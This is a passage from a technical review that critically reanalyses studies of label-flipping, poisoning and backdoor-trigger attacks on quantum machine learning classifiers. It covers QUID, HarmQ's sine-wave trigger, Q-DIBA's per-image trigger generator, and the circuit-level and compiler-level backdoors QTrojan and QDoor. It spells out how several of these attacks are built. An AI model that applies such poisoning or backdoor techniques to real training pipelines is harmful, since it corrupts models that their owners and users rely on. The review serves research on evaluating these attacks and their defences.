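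Most of this pattern follows from how many flipped labels go to each wrong class. In a four-class dataset, random flips spread the labels of one class over the three wrong classes, whereas QUID can flip them all to the same one.

| Poison ratio | Samples with the true label | Each wrong label, random flips | Wrong label, if all flips agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 50% |
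| 0.7 | 30% | 23% | 70% |

With K classes, the true label remains the most common under random flips until the poison ratio reaches (K − 1)/K, or 0.75 for four classes. If the flips always change a given class to the same wrong label, that label becomes the most common once the ratio passes one half. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of input will then give the attacker's label almost every time. This explains how accuracy can fall to 1% when guessing would achieve 25%.

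An attacker could produce the same majorities without looking at the encoded states, for example by relabelling poisoned 0s as 1, 1s as 2, 2s as 3 and 3s as 0. Kundu and Ghosh compare QUID only with random flips, so their results do not separate the effect of the distances from the effect of sending all flips to one class. In two-class tasks, there is only one wrong label to choose, so QUID can differ from random flipping only by not flipping the few samples whose own class is the most distant.

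A poison ratio of 0.5 also means that the attacker has changed half the labels in the dataset. A customer who rechecked even a small random sample would notice. At a ratio of 0.1, which is easier to hide, Kundu and Ghosh found little damage in most of their tests.

### Random flips on quantum and classical models

Nowmi and colleagues tested label flipping and QUID on larger tasks and included a classical network for comparison. Their quantum models had nine qubits and between 2 and 50 layers. The datasets were MNIST, with all ten digits, and AZ-Class, which describes the behaviour of Android malware from 23 families. Principal component analysis reduced the inputs to nine features for angle encoding and 512 for amplitude encoding, while the classical network received the unreduced features. Nowmi and colleagues trained every model without noise and averaged the results of three runs.

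"Universal, transferred and data-poisoning attacks on quantum machine learning models" tests label flipping by giving half of the training samples random wrong labels. It reports relative accuracy, the fraction of a model's clean accuracy that remains after the flipping. The quantum models kept at least 0.91 of their accuracy in every case but one, while the classical network kept about 0.50. The comparison is less lopsided in absolute accuracy, which is each ratio multiplied by the model's clean accuracy.

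| Model | Digits, clean | Digits, half flipped | Malware, clean | Malware, half flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical network | 96.6% | 48% | 95.9% | 49% |
| Angle, 2 layers | 66.0% | 61% | 49.8% | 46% |
| Angle, 5 layers | 68.0% | 65% | 52.3% | 48% |
| Angle, 10 layers | 83.6% | 66% | 54.8% | 50% |
| Amplitude, 2 layers | 50.7% | 52% | 40.1% | 38% |
| Amplitude, 10 layers | 79.8% | 76% | 55.0% | 51% |
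| Amplitude, 50 layers | 92.6% | 90% | 67.0% | 62% |

On malware, most of the poisoned quantum models have about the same accuracy as the poisoned classical network. The 2-layer angle-encoded model keeps 0.93 of its clean-data accuracy and the classical network keeps 0.51, but the quantum model ends at 46% accuracy and the classical network at 49%. The quantum model's ratio is high mainly because it had learned little from clean data.

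Nowmi and colleagues suggest that the gap in relative accuracy arose because the quantum models had less accuracy to lose and because compressing the inputs removed detail that a model could use to memorise wrong labels. Both reasons fit the shallow models, but neither fits the 50-layer amplitude-encoded model on digits, which started at 92.6% accuracy, close to the classical network, and lost only about 3 points. Its 512 features also retain most of the information in a 784-pixel image.

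This model's small number of parameters is a better explanation. The attack gave wrong labels to 30,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Even with four adjustable angles per qubit in each layer, 50 layers on nine qubits have only 1,800 parameters. A model of this size cannot memorise 30,000 unrelated labels, but it can learn the most common label for each kind of image. Under random flips, the most common label is still the correct one, because it makes up half of the labels and each wrong digit makes up less than 6%.

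The classical network's result looks like nearly complete memorisation. A model that copied the label of the most similar training image would be correct about half as often as before, or 48% on both datasets. Such memorisation is surprising because Nowmi and colleagues stopped training when performance no longer improved, which usually prevents much of it. A fairer test would use a classical network with about as many parameters as the circuit and the same 512 features.

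### QUID on ten digits

For QUID, Nowmi and colleagues trained on subsets with 700 samples per class and measured new baselines. They compared each sample with one precomputed prototype per class, whereas Kundu and Ghosh compared it with every clean sample. The table shows their ratios for the digits converted to accuracies.

| Model | Clean | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
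| Angle, 2 layers | 41.9% | 29% | 10% | 9% |
| Angle, 5 layers | 53.9% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Angle, 10 layers | 55.8% | 45% | 11% | 11% |
| Amplitude, 2 layers | 45.5% | 25% | 13% | 12% |
| Amplitude, 10 layers | 60.8% | 38% | 13% | 12% |
| Amplitude, 50 layers | 84.3% | 62% | 19% | 15% |

When QUID changed 30% of the labels, the accuracy of most models fell close to the 10% expected from guessing. On malware, changing half the labels left accuracy between 5% and 7%, compared with 4% for guessing. The models that withstood random flips of half the labels failed when QUID changed fewer than a third.

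Nowmi and colleagues conclude that amplitude encoding is more vulnerable to QUID than angle encoding and that the damage grows with depth. The accuracies give limited support to these conclusions. On malware at a poisoning ratio of 0.5, the amplitude-encoded model with 2 layers keeps 21% of its clean accuracy and the one with 50 layers keeps 9%, but their accuracies after poisoning are 7% and 5%. Both are close to guessing, and the deeper model keeps a smaller share mostly because its clean accuracy was higher. On digits, the angle-encoded models keep a larger share of their accuracy than the amplitude-encoded ones at a poisoning ratio of 0.1, but not at 0.3 or 0.5.

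The label counts above cannot explain the collapse at 0.3, because 70% of the samples still carry their true labels. The missing factor may be confidence. Let q be the probability that a cleanly trained model gives the true class of an input. If a model fits the poisoned labels as well as it fitted the clean ones, random flips change the probability of every class k to

q′_k = (1 − εK/(K − 1)) q_k + ε/(K − 1).

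For ten classes and ε = 0.5, flipping the labels changes each class probability q_k to 0.44q_k + 0.06. The probabilities move closer together but keep their order, so the model's answer stays the same even if its probability was only slightly higher than the next.

QUID's wrong label depends on the input, so similar inputs receive the same wrong label. The true label's probability falls to about (1 − ε)q, while the attacker's label receives at least ε. The true label wins only if

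q > ε/(1 − ε),

which is 0.11 for a ratio of 0.1, 0.43 for 0.3 and 1 for 0.5. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.35 and every other digit less. It survives random flips of half the labels, but at a QUID ratio of 0.3 the correct digit drops to 0.25 and the attacker's label has at least 0.30.

Qiu's merged circuit was accurate without being confident. If the ten-digit models were similarly unsure, that would explain both results. The condition also fits the smaller losses in Kundu and Ghosh's four-class tasks at a ratio of 0.3, where a model has fewer alternatives to rule out. It does not explain the losses at a ratio of 0.1, where a confidence of 0.11 should be enough but the best model still lost 22 points.

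The prototypes may have made the attack stronger. If a prototype is the average density matrix ρ̄ of a class, its squared distance from a pure state ρ is

1 + Tr(ρ̄²) − 2 Tr(ρρ̄).

A class whose members resemble each other has a larger Tr(ρ̄²) and so appears far from almost every sample. QUID may therefore flip labels from many classes to that one. The expression is also linear in ρ, like the averages that a quantum circuit measures, so the circuit can easily learn the rule behind the wrong labels. Counting the labels that QUID assigned and the poisoned models' predictions would show whether this happened.

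### A claim of natural resistance

In *Superior resilience to poisoning and amenability to unlearning in quantum machine learning*, Chen and Zhang (2025) argue that quantum models are inherently resistant to wrong labels. They compared amplitude-encoded circuits with classical networks on two binary classification tasks. One was distinguishing the digits 1 and 9, with 500 training images. The other was identifying the phase of a chain of 12 magnetic spins from its lowest-energy state, with 197 training states. They flipped a fraction α of the training labels at random and measured accuracy on clean validation data.

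The classical networks lost accuracy steadily as α increased, while the quantum models stayed accurate until α was almost one half and then dropped sharply. Before that drop, the quantum models' accuracy on the corrupted training set fell, so they were not fitting the flipped labels. Replacing inputs with random vectors did much less harm to either type of model, except to the classical network on the spin task when over 80% of the data was random. Chen and Zhang compare the drop at one half to a phase transition and take it as a sign that the quantum models learn in a fundamentally different way.

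The position of the drop does not depend on whether the model is quantum. With two classes, flipping 70% of the labels is the same as swapping the class names and then flipping 30%. For any training method that treats the two labels alike, the average accuracies at flipped fractions α and 1 − α therefore add up to 100%, so every such model, classical or quantum, has an average accuracy of 50% at α = 0.5.

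How steeply accuracy drops depends on how many labels the model effectively averages. A model that copies the label of the nearest training example is wrong 30% of the time at α = 0.3. One that takes a majority vote among the nearest 25 examples is wrong about 2% of the time, if they all belong to the same class. As α increases, the first model's accuracy declines steadily, while the second's stays high until α is close to one half. The two curves resemble those of Chen and Zhang's classical and quantum models.

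Model size may explain why the classical network memorised its training examples while the quantum circuits averaged over theirs. Counting one angle per gate, the circuits have 234 parameters for the digits and 188 for the spin chain. The classical network has more than 12,000 for the digits and about 525,000 for the spin chain, which is ample to memorise each of the 197 spin-chain training examples.

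Chen and Zhang checked whether model size matters by varying the models on the spin task. Their smallest classical network had hidden layers of only eight and two neurons, but it still had about 65,000 parameters because each quantum state enters as 8,192 numbers. Their deepest circuit had only 329 parameters, so the check does not rule out size as the explanation. The spin task also favours a simple model. Its states, like the Ising states, lie along a single curve, and each validation state lies between neighbouring training states, so a network that memorises its training data will reproduce a neighbour's wrong label.

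Their second argument concerns the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. The classical network's total curvature was on the order of a hundred times higher after training on flipped labels than after clean training, while the quantum model's hardly changed. They conclude that the quantum model's loss landscape is more stable.

Part of this contrast comes from prediction confidence. In the simplified one-neuron model, the curvature is x²p(1 − p), where x is the input and p the predicted probability. When a clean network predicts p = 0.999, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001. If wrong labels reduce p to 0.7, the factor rises to 0.21, about 200 times larger. The ratio is so high largely because the clean network's predictions were extremely confident. The quantum model's output is a measured average between −1 and 1, which limits how confident its predictions can become.

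In the corresponding one-qubit model, the curvature has an extra term that can become negative for a mislabelled sample. Chen and Zhang attribute the resistance to this. The term arises because the output is a cosine of the trainable angle. A classical neuron with a cosine activation function would have the same curvature.

### Quantum models can memorise wrong labels

Gil-Fuster, Eisert and Bravo-Prieto (2023), in *Understanding quantum machine learning also requires rethinking generalization*, trained quantum convolutional networks on random labels. The task was to classify the lowest-energy states of a spin chain into four phases, with 8, 16 or 32 qubits and 5 to 20 training states. With up to ten training states, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new states. With larger training sets, fitting every label became harder.

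The researchers also randomised only some of the labels, using 8 qubits and four, six or eight training states. The networks reached 100% training accuracy in every run, and the error on new states rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 75% expected from guessing. Chen and Zhang found this gradual decline in accuracy only in classical networks.

A theorem in the paper shows that memorisation is possible on larger systems. Let W be the matrix of overlaps between N training states, with entries Tr(ρᵢρⱼ). If W is well-conditioned, meaning roughly that no state is nearly a combination of the others, there is a measurement that returns any chosen list of labels y. One can build it as a weighted sum of the training states,

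M = Σⱼ cⱼρⱼ, with c = W⁻¹y,

because Tr(ρᵢM) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ = yᵢ. Gil-Fuster and colleagues prove that a circuit of manageable depth can carry out such a measurement when N grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of qubits. They give a second version for trainable circuits under stricter conditions on the states. The theorems say that suitable circuits exist, which leaves open whether a given shallow circuit can fit a given dataset.

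Chen and Zhang reply that Gil-Fuster and colleagues show what quantum models can learn, whereas their own results show what these models tend to learn when the data contain a real pattern. The distinction is reasonable, but neither experiment isolates such a tendency. Eight training states in four classes provide about two examples per class, so there is hardly a majority label to follow. Chen and Zhang's circuits have roughly one parameter for every one or two training examples, while their classical networks have dozens to thousands of parameters per example.

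Capacity relative to the amount of data explains both sets of results. A quantum model can memorise a small enough training set but has to average over a larger one. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) similarly reports that robustness on a small two-class problem depended mainly on expressive capacity, not on the type of model. That study added random noise to the inputs instead of flipping labels, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

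### A comparison at equal size

If capacity were the whole explanation, a classical model with the same number of parameters should do equally well. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (Epa, Epa and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on six sets of medical images. In both models, a large pretrained image network with fixed parameters extracted the features, and a trainable layer compressed them to eight numbers. One model passed these numbers to a simulated quantum circuit with eight qubits and four layers, while the other used an ordinary neural network layer instead of the circuit. On the tissue images, the two models had 6,369 and 6,449 trainable parameters, about 99% of which were outside the circuit or the layer that replaced it.

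| Dataset | Classical, clean | Circuit, clean | Classical, 50% noise | Circuit, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 90.9% | 90.9% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| Retinal scans | 65.5% | 65.6% | 49.8% | 58.0% |
| Organs, first view | 89.1% | 88.3% | 75.3% | 82.3% |
| Organs, second view | 83.8% | 85.7% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Blood cells | 91.1% | 91.2% | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| Skin lesions | 75.6% | 75.2% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

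With random noise on half of the labels, the circuit had an advantage of 3 to 11 points on five datasets and none on skin lesions. The clean accuracies were nearly equal, so low baselines do not explain these differences. This is the best evidence so far that a quantum circuit can improve resistance to random label errors.

The advantage is far smaller than Nowmi and colleagues found. The classical model kept 87% of its clean accuracy on tissue samples, whereas their classical network kept about half on digits and malware. Much of the gap they found therefore probably came from the size and training of their classical network.

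Epa and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to the circuit's smoothness. The circuit encodes each of the eight numbers once, as a rotation angle z, so its measured averages vary with z only as a weighted sum of 1, sin z and cos z. Training therefore cannot make any average change faster than z. A classical layer has no such limit and can bend its decision boundary sharply around individual samples. On tissue samples with half the labels corrupted, small changes to the eight numbers changed the classical layer's output about twice as much as the circuit's.

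The circuit could still memorise random labels. When Epa and colleagues trained both models on completely random labels, the circuit matched 36.1% of them and the classical layer 39.1%, compared with 11.1% expected by chance. In a longer run with half the labels corrupted, the circuit's accuracy on clean test images fell 2.5 points from its peak, while the classical layer's fell 6.5. Neither model had memorised many of the wrong labels by the end, so the models differed in how stable their accuracy was.

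Smoothness is not specific to quantum models. A classical layer built from the same sines and cosines would have the same limit, and Epa and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the advantage is intrinsically quantum. Their proposed next step is a comparison with equally smooth classical layers. They also predict that circuits that encode the data repeatedly will lose much of the advantage, because repetition allows higher frequencies.

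An attacker may also choose label errors that a smooth model does not resist. Epa and colleagues tested a more realistic noise in which ambiguous images were more likely to receive a wrong label. With 20% of this noise, their model was 4 to 8 points behind a classical method designed for noisy labels on all four datasets tested. At 50%, the results were mixed. Epa and colleagues suggest that such errors partly follow the smooth structure of the classes, so a smooth model learns them along with the correct labels. The same reasoning applies to QUID, whose wrong labels vary smoothly with the encoded state.

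### Damage from a small number of flips

All the large losses described so far involved flipping the labels of at least 10% of the training samples, but *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* reports a large loss from a smaller share. The detector was a 4-qubit circuit with 24 parameters. Unlike the flips in the studies of random errors, all the flips relabeled attack traffic as harmless.

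| Attack labels flipped | Share of all training samples | Attacks missed | Mean accuracy over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 of 1,134 (5%) | 2.8% | 0% | 86.8% |
| 113 of 1,134 (10%) | 5.7% | 0% | 90.2% |
| 170 of 1,134 (15%) | 8.5% | 38.7% | 76.4% |

Flipping the labels of up to 10% of the attacks in the training data had no measurable effect. At 15%, the detector from the run with the best validation accuracy missed more than a third of the attacks in the test set. False alarms fell at the same time because the model had become more likely to classify traffic as harmless.

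The variation between runs suggests how so few flips could have this effect. Without poisoning, the five runs had a mean accuracy of 85.5% and a standard deviation of 8.0 points. They may have fallen into two groups, since three runs near 92% and two near 76% would produce these numbers. With 15% of labels flipped, all five runs were within about a point of 76%. The flips may therefore have made training always settle on a poor solution that it sometimes reached on clean data. The accuracies of the individual runs would confirm or refute this.

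If this explanation is right, a model's small size prevents it from memorising individual wrong labels but also creates a weakness. The model has few good solutions to choose from, and a modest bias in the labels can make a worse one look better. Random flips in both directions would not expose this weakness because they largely cancel out. A test of natural resistance should therefore include one-sided flips and flips that depend on the input, at poison ratios below 10%.

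## Experiments with triggers planted in training data

Label flipping lowers a model's accuracy, so a customer can notice it by testing the model on clean data. A backdoor attack avoids this drop in accuracy because training minimises the loss on the clean and triggered samples together. A model with enough capacity learns the ordinary task from the clean samples and a link between the trigger and the attacker's target class from the triggered ones.

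The attack success rate here is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. A cleanly trained model also assigns some triggered inputs to that class, because it makes ordinary errors and because a large trigger can act as a universal perturbation that works without any poisoning. The success rate therefore needs a baseline, such as a cleanly trained model's rate on the same triggered inputs. None of the experiments below includes this control, although Nowmi and colleagues compare one attack with random guessing.

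The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the trigger. *A backdoor attack against quantum neural networks with limited information* (Huang and Zhang, 2023) optimises it using the dataset, without relying on knowledge of the target's structure or encoding. QUAP (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a universal perturbation optimised over several quantum classifiers. *HarmQ* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a sine wave to the image, which can be computed without a model. The same group's *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (Q-DIBA, 2026) trains a generator that gives every image its own trigger.

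| Attack | What the attacker needs | Circuits tested | Training samples altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhang, as replicated by Nowmi and colleagues | Training data and the circuit's design | 9 qubits, 2 to 50 layers | 0.4% to 5%, labels unchanged |
| QUAP, as re-run for HarmQ | Training data | 8 qubits, 10 layers | Not stated |
| HarmQ | Training data | 8 qubits, 10 to 50 layers | Not stated |
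| Q-DIBA | Control of the whole training process | 8 qubits, 10 to 30 layers | 20% of each batch, half of them relabelled |

Only Huang and Zhang's attack has been replicated by an unrelated group that reports success rates in detail. The results for HarmQ and Q-DIBA come only from simulations by the group that proposed both.

### Why a small patch can fail

BadNets, the classical attack that stamps a small patch on images, had almost no effect in the HarmQ experiments. The circuit sorted digits or clothing into four classes, with the first class as the target, and the attack's success rate was 2.8% on digits and 5.3% on clothing. These rates must exclude images that already belong to the target class, because those make up about a quarter of the test set. A model with 92.6% accuracy and evenly spread errors would assign 2.5% of the other digits to the target class without any attack, so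 the circuit had apparently learned nothing about the patch.

Zhang and colleagues first blame downsampling, which mixes the patch with the pixels around it. The effect depends on the final image size. When average pooling shrinks an image from 28×28 to 4×4 pixels, each new pixel averages 49 old ones, and a white 3×3 patch in a black corner becomes a single pixel at 18% brightness. At 16×16, the size used in these experiments, each new pixel covers only about three old ones, so the corner pixel stays white and its neighbours keep 50% to 70% of their brightness. Downsampling alone therefore can't explain why a 3×3 patch would fail, though Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of theirs.

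Amplitude encoding imposes a stricter limit because it rescales the whole image to length 1. The downsampled patch has a length of about 1.5 and a typical digit image about 5, so the states with and without the patch have a fidelity of about 0.92. By the robustness guarantee described earlier, adding the patch cannot change the label that a circuit gives an image if the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes is above 0.58. The backdoored circuit therefore has to keep this gap at or below 0.58 for every image that the trigger should flip, while training on clean images pushes the gap wider. By contrast, an ordinary network can give the nine pixels of the patch as much weight as the backdoor requires. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also analyse the minimum perturbation that a backdoor requires in models with classical and quantum parts, in *Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid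 Classical-Quantum Neural Networks*.

Under angle encoding, a trigger can change one qubit completely, whatever the other features are. *QDoor* (2023) includes a test of a classical-style trigger that occupied one of eight qubits and was added to 8% of the images. Before compilation, its success rate was 100% on two digits, 79% on two types of clothing and just over 60% on the four-class tasks, where clean accuracy was about 64%. So small circuits can learn a simple trigger if it takes up enough of the input. Noise was a bigger obstacle. On the noisier of two IBM devices, the success rate fell to 31% or less on the two digits and to between 0% and 2.4% on clothing.

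### Triggers computed on a substitute model

Nowmi and colleagues describe the attack by Huang and Zhang as a clean-label attack with three steps:

1. The attacker trains a proxy model with the same architecture as the target.
2. Using gradients from the proxy, the attacker computes one perturbation that changes no feature by more than ε. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker adds the trigger to some training samples of the target class and leaves their labels alone.

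The model can then learn to associate the trigger with the target class. Nowmi and colleagues write that the attacker has access only to the training data, but building a proxy with the same architecture also requires knowing the circuit's design. Zhang and colleagues describe the original proxies as classical networks, which would require less knowledge.

Nowmi and colleagues adapted the attack to the 9-qubit models and the datasets of 700 samples per class that they also used for QUID. Their poison ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 must be shares of the target class, because 30% of the ten-digit training set would be 2,100 samples and the target class has only 700. So the attacker altered 1% to 5% of all digit training samples and 0.4% to 2.2% of all malware training samples. The table gives the success rates without simulated noise.

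| Model | Digits, 1% | Digits, 3% | Digits, 5% | Malware, 0.4% | Malware, 1.3% | Malware, 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, 2 layers | 97% | 100% | 99% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Amplitude, 10 layers | 98% | 99% | 99% | 45% | 97% | 100% |
| Amplitude, 50 layers | 96% | 98% | 99% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| Angle, 2 layers | 10% | 34% | 98% | 11% | 34% | 59% |
| Angle, 5 layers | 77% | 90% | 91% | 5% | 35% | 64% |
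| Angle, 10 layers | 61% | 76% | 79% | 3% | 28% | 63% |

The attack worked in most settings. The poisoned models kept at least 90% of the clean models' accuracy on clean data, and some were more accurate than the clean models. For example, the 10-layer amplitude-encoded model reached about 72% on clean digits with poisoning and 61% without it. Nowmi and colleagues trained the baselines for 30 epochs but used early stopping in the attack experiments, so the two accuracies may not be fully comparable.

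With amplitude encoding, altering 70 of 7,000 images was enough for a success rate of 96% to 98% on digits. The missing control matters most for this result, because the attacker optimised the trigger on a proxy with the same architecture as the target, and the trigger might send most digits to the target class even in an unpoisoned model. On malware, the success rate rose from about 55% to nearly 100% as the attacker altered more samples, so poisoning clearly contributed there. Running the experiment with a poison ratio of zero would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the poisoning on both datasets.

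Nowmi and colleagues attribute the weaker results for angle encoding to re-uploading, which encodes the features again in every layer and, they believe, dilutes the trigger. The number of features may explain the results more simply. A trigger that changes each of 512 features by ε has a length of 22.6ε, while one that changes nine features has a length of 3ε. Nowmi and colleagues do not state ε or say whether the attacker adds the trigger before or after principal component analysis, so the relative size of the triggers is unknown. Comparing the encodings at equal fidelity would be fairer.

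Nowmi and colleagues also tested the backdoored models with simulated depolarising noise at p = 0.01. For amplitude-encoded models with 2 or 10 layers, the success rate stayed above 95% at the two higher poison ratios. At 50 layers, it fell below 8% because the model no longer worked. They conclude that the trigger is stored in the trained parameters and persists as long as the model functions.

The comparison with the noisy baseline may be unreliable. In the 2-layer amplitude-encoded model for malware, noise reduced the clean model's accuracy from 34% to 7.5%, but the backdoored model stayed at about 35% with or without noise. Poisoning a few samples should not protect a circuit against noise. The simulation of the clean model may have included noise in the many gates that prepare an amplitude-encoded state, while the simulation of the backdoored model did not. In that case, the attack's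 persistence in shallow amplitude-encoded circuits would depend on nearly perfect state preparation.

QUAP optimises the trigger over several quantum classifiers at once to deal with an unknown target. This resembles the summed loss that Gong and Deng used for universal adversarial examples, but the attacker plants the resulting perturbation in the training data. Nowmi and colleagues, who did not replicate QUAP, report that it achieves high success rates across different circuits. But in the re-run for HarmQ, its success rate was only 3.4% on digits and 24% on clothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ensemble of classifiers may not represent an unseen target well enough.

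### A trigger as large as the image

HarmQ avoids the problem of transfer because it computes the trigger without a model. The attacker numbers the cells of a 16×16 grid row by row and changes the brightness of cell p by

δ(p) = A · sin(2πfp/256).

In the main experiments, A is 0.5 and f is 1, so the wave brightens the top half of the image and darkens the bottom half. The attacker enlarges this pattern to 28×28 pixels, adds it to some training images and relabels those images as the target class. Each grid cell becomes a block of equal-valued pixels, which is meant to preserve the pattern when the defender shrinks the image.

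Zhang and colleagues tested three circuit designs with 10, 20 and 50 layers. The attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time in all 18 combinations of circuit and dataset. Most backdoored models were within about a percentage point of the clean models' accuracy, and the largest loss was 3.1 points. One circuit's reported accuracy on digits rose from 95.2% to 99.3% after poisoning, which may be a misprint. The attack also worked with three methods of downsampling. All the circuits used amplitude encoding, and the simulations contained no noise.

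HarmQ's trigger, a full sine wave with an amplitude of 0.5 over 256 pixels, has a norm of √32, or about 5.7, which is larger than that of a typical digit image. If the image and the wave are roughly orthogonal, the fidelity between the original and triggered states is about 0.44. The trigger is also larger than the additive perturbation that Anil and colleagues illustrated, whose norm could be at most 4.8. Their strongest perturbations made clean four-class models assign nearly every image to one class. A clean model might likewise assign nearly all of HarmQ's triggered images to one class, possibly the attacker's target class.

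Zhang and colleagues explain the success differently, arguing that shallow circuits that encode data as rotation angles learn a slow sine wave more easily than a patch with sharp edges. Like the re-upload circuit described earlier, these circuits compute a sum of sines and cosines, and shallow ones can use only low frequencies ω. But ω describes how quickly the output changes with the value of a feature, while the trigger's frequency describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Their circuits also used amplitude encoding, so the output was a quadratic function of the rescaled pixels, not a sum of sines and cosines.

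Their experiments do not show whether the trigger's smoothness matters. The success rate was at least 99.5% for every frequency from 0.5 to 5 cycles per image, but they tested no rapidly varying patterns. Success fell to 82% on digits and 85% on clothing when they built the wave on a 2×2 grid, which gives four uniform blocks with the same total length, so the trigger's shape has some effect. Testing a scrambled version of the sine wave would show whether the trigger must be smooth or only large. A BadNets patch of equal length would make the comparison with classical triggers fair.

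Zhang and colleagues also plotted the distances between the final quantum states and found that HarmQ's triggered images formed a separate cluster, while BadNets images overlapped with clean ones. They interpret this as evidence that the circuit learned to recognise HarmQ's trigger. However, the distance they used depends only on the overlap between two states, which a noiseless circuit cannot change, trained or not, because its gates are unitary. The plot therefore reflects how far each trigger moves the encoded images. HarmQ's trigger is larger than the image, so one would expect its triggered images to form a separate cluster.

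### A different trigger for every image

A fixed trigger leaves the same pattern in every poisoned sample, which gives a defender something to search for. Q-DIBA replaces it with a small neural network that generates a trigger for each image. The attacker trains this generator together with the target circuit and divides each batch of training images into three groups:

- 80% stay unchanged.
- 10% receive their own trigger and the label of the target class.
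- 10% receive a trigger generated for another image and keep their correct label.

The last group trains the circuit to ignore triggers that belong to other images. The attacker has to control the training process, which a dishonest training provider could do but someone who only supplies data could not. The poison ratio is hard to compare with those of the other attacks, because the groups are redrawn for every batch and most images are altered at some point during 100 epochs.

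On digits, the backdoored circuits had a clean accuracy of 92% to 95%, 2 to 4 points below that of clean circuits. The attack's success rate was 95% to 98% on digits and 87% to 96% on clothing. When Zhang and colleagues gave images a trigger made for a different image, the circuits still classified 92% to 95% of the digits and 85% to 87% of the clothing correctly. They trained each circuit jointly with its generator and did not test whether a generator made for one circuit works on another.

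The triggers are much smaller than HarmQ's. No pixel changes by more than 2% of the image's brightness range, so the perturbation to a 16×16 image has a length of at most about 0.32, and the fidelity for a typical digit is at least 0.996. By the robustness guarantee, such a change can alter the label only if the probabilities of the two most likely classes differ by less than about 0.13. If the circuit's measurements determine the label directly, a 95% success rate implies that almost all the digits had gaps this small. The circuits would then be accurate but have very low confidence, like Qiu's merged classifier, and ordinary adversarial perturbations might fool them just as easily.

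Q-DIBA may be closer to an evasion attack than to a backdoor, because a generator trained with the circuit's gradients could learn to produce adversarial examples. The test with swapped triggers does not rule this out, since an ordinary adversarial perturbation is also tailored to one image and often fails on others. In separate white-box tests by Nowmi and colleagues, FGSM with ε = 0.01 reduced the accuracy of an unpoisoned 50-layer amplitude-encoded model on digits to 30% of its value without the attack, although the features may have been scaled differently. A useful control would be to train the same generator against a fixed, cleanly trained circuit, since the poisoning would be unnecessary if the generator succeeded about as often.

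Zhang and colleagues attribute much of Q-DIBA's success to an extra loss term. For each batch, they average the density matrices of the images with their own triggers and those of the images with swapped triggers, and penalise the model if the two averages are less than a distance of 1 apart. They compute these matrices after the trainable circuit U in order to guide its training. But for any two density matrices ρ and σ,

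Tr[(UρU† − UσU†)²] = Tr[(ρ − σ)²],

so the distance does not depend on U, and the extra term gives the circuit's parameters no gradient. It can influence training only through the generator, whose triggers move each density matrix by at most about 0.09. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that removing the term lowered clean accuracy on digits from 95.5% to 84.9% and the success rate from 98.6% to 66.1%. Repeated runs with different starting parameters would show whether the term really has such a large effect.

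### Different results for the same attacks

The HarmQ and Q-DIBA papers both compare several attacks on the same two datasets. "Q-FGSM" in the table is the group's re-run of Huang and Zhang's attack.

| Attack | Digits, HarmQ paper | Digits, Q-DIBA paper | Clothing, HarmQ paper | Clothing, Q-DIBA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Q-FGSM | 44.3% | 55.5% | 49.6% | 52.6% |
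| QUAP | 3.4% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 26.7% |
| HarmQ | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Q-DIBA | – | 97.9% | – | 96.8% |

QUAP's success rate on digits is seven times higher in the second paper than in the first, and neither paper gives the trigger sizes or poison ratios that might explain the difference. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. The low rates for Q-FGSM contrast with the 96% to 100% that Nowmi and colleagues found for amplitude-encoded models on digits. If the re-runs used classical proxies, this would fit the earlier finding that attacks often transfer poorly from classical networks to amplitude-encoded circuits.

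Some of the clean accuracies in the two papers are also hard to reconcile. For one circuit design, the HarmQ paper reports 98.76% on digits and 91.50% on clothing with 50 layers, and the Q-DIBA paper reports the same values with 30 layers. For another design, both papers report 91.80% on clothing, again with 50 layers in one and 30 in the other. These matches suggest a copying or labelling error in at least one of the papers. An independent replication with published code would be more informative than further comparisons by the same group.

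### Backdoors in the circuit or the compiler

QTrojan and QDoor need access to the circuit or its training, so checking a customer's training data would not stop them. QTrojan inserts gates before and after the encoding layer, meant to replace every input with one fixed state. QDoor trains a circuit whose backdoor stays inactive until the user's compiler approximates the circuit with fewer gates. After approximation, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0% to between 70% and 100% on two-class tasks and between 46% and 81% on four-class tasks, depending on the dataset, the device and the coarseness of the approximation. Nowmi and colleagues tested QTrojan on ten digits and 23 malware families. Its highest success rate on digits was 17% without noise and 21% with it, compared with 10% for random guessing. On malware, it was 7% with or without noise, compared with 4% for random guessing. The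 original QTrojan study reported 100% on two and four classes, and Nowmi and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger number of classes.

Another possible reason the attack failed is that it did not suit the encoding. If QTrojan replaced every input with the same state, a noiseless model would give every input the same label. The success rate in each run would then be 0% or 100%, and an average over three runs could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The reported averages, such as 17.1% and 5.6%, show that information about the inputs still reached the circuit. The inserted gates cancel an R_Y rotation of a qubit that starts in |0⟩, but they do not cancel an R_X rotation or data that the circuit encodes again in later layers. A test with a single layer of R_Y encoding and ten classes could separate the effect of the encoding from that of the number of classes.

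## Evidence from noise models and quantum hardware

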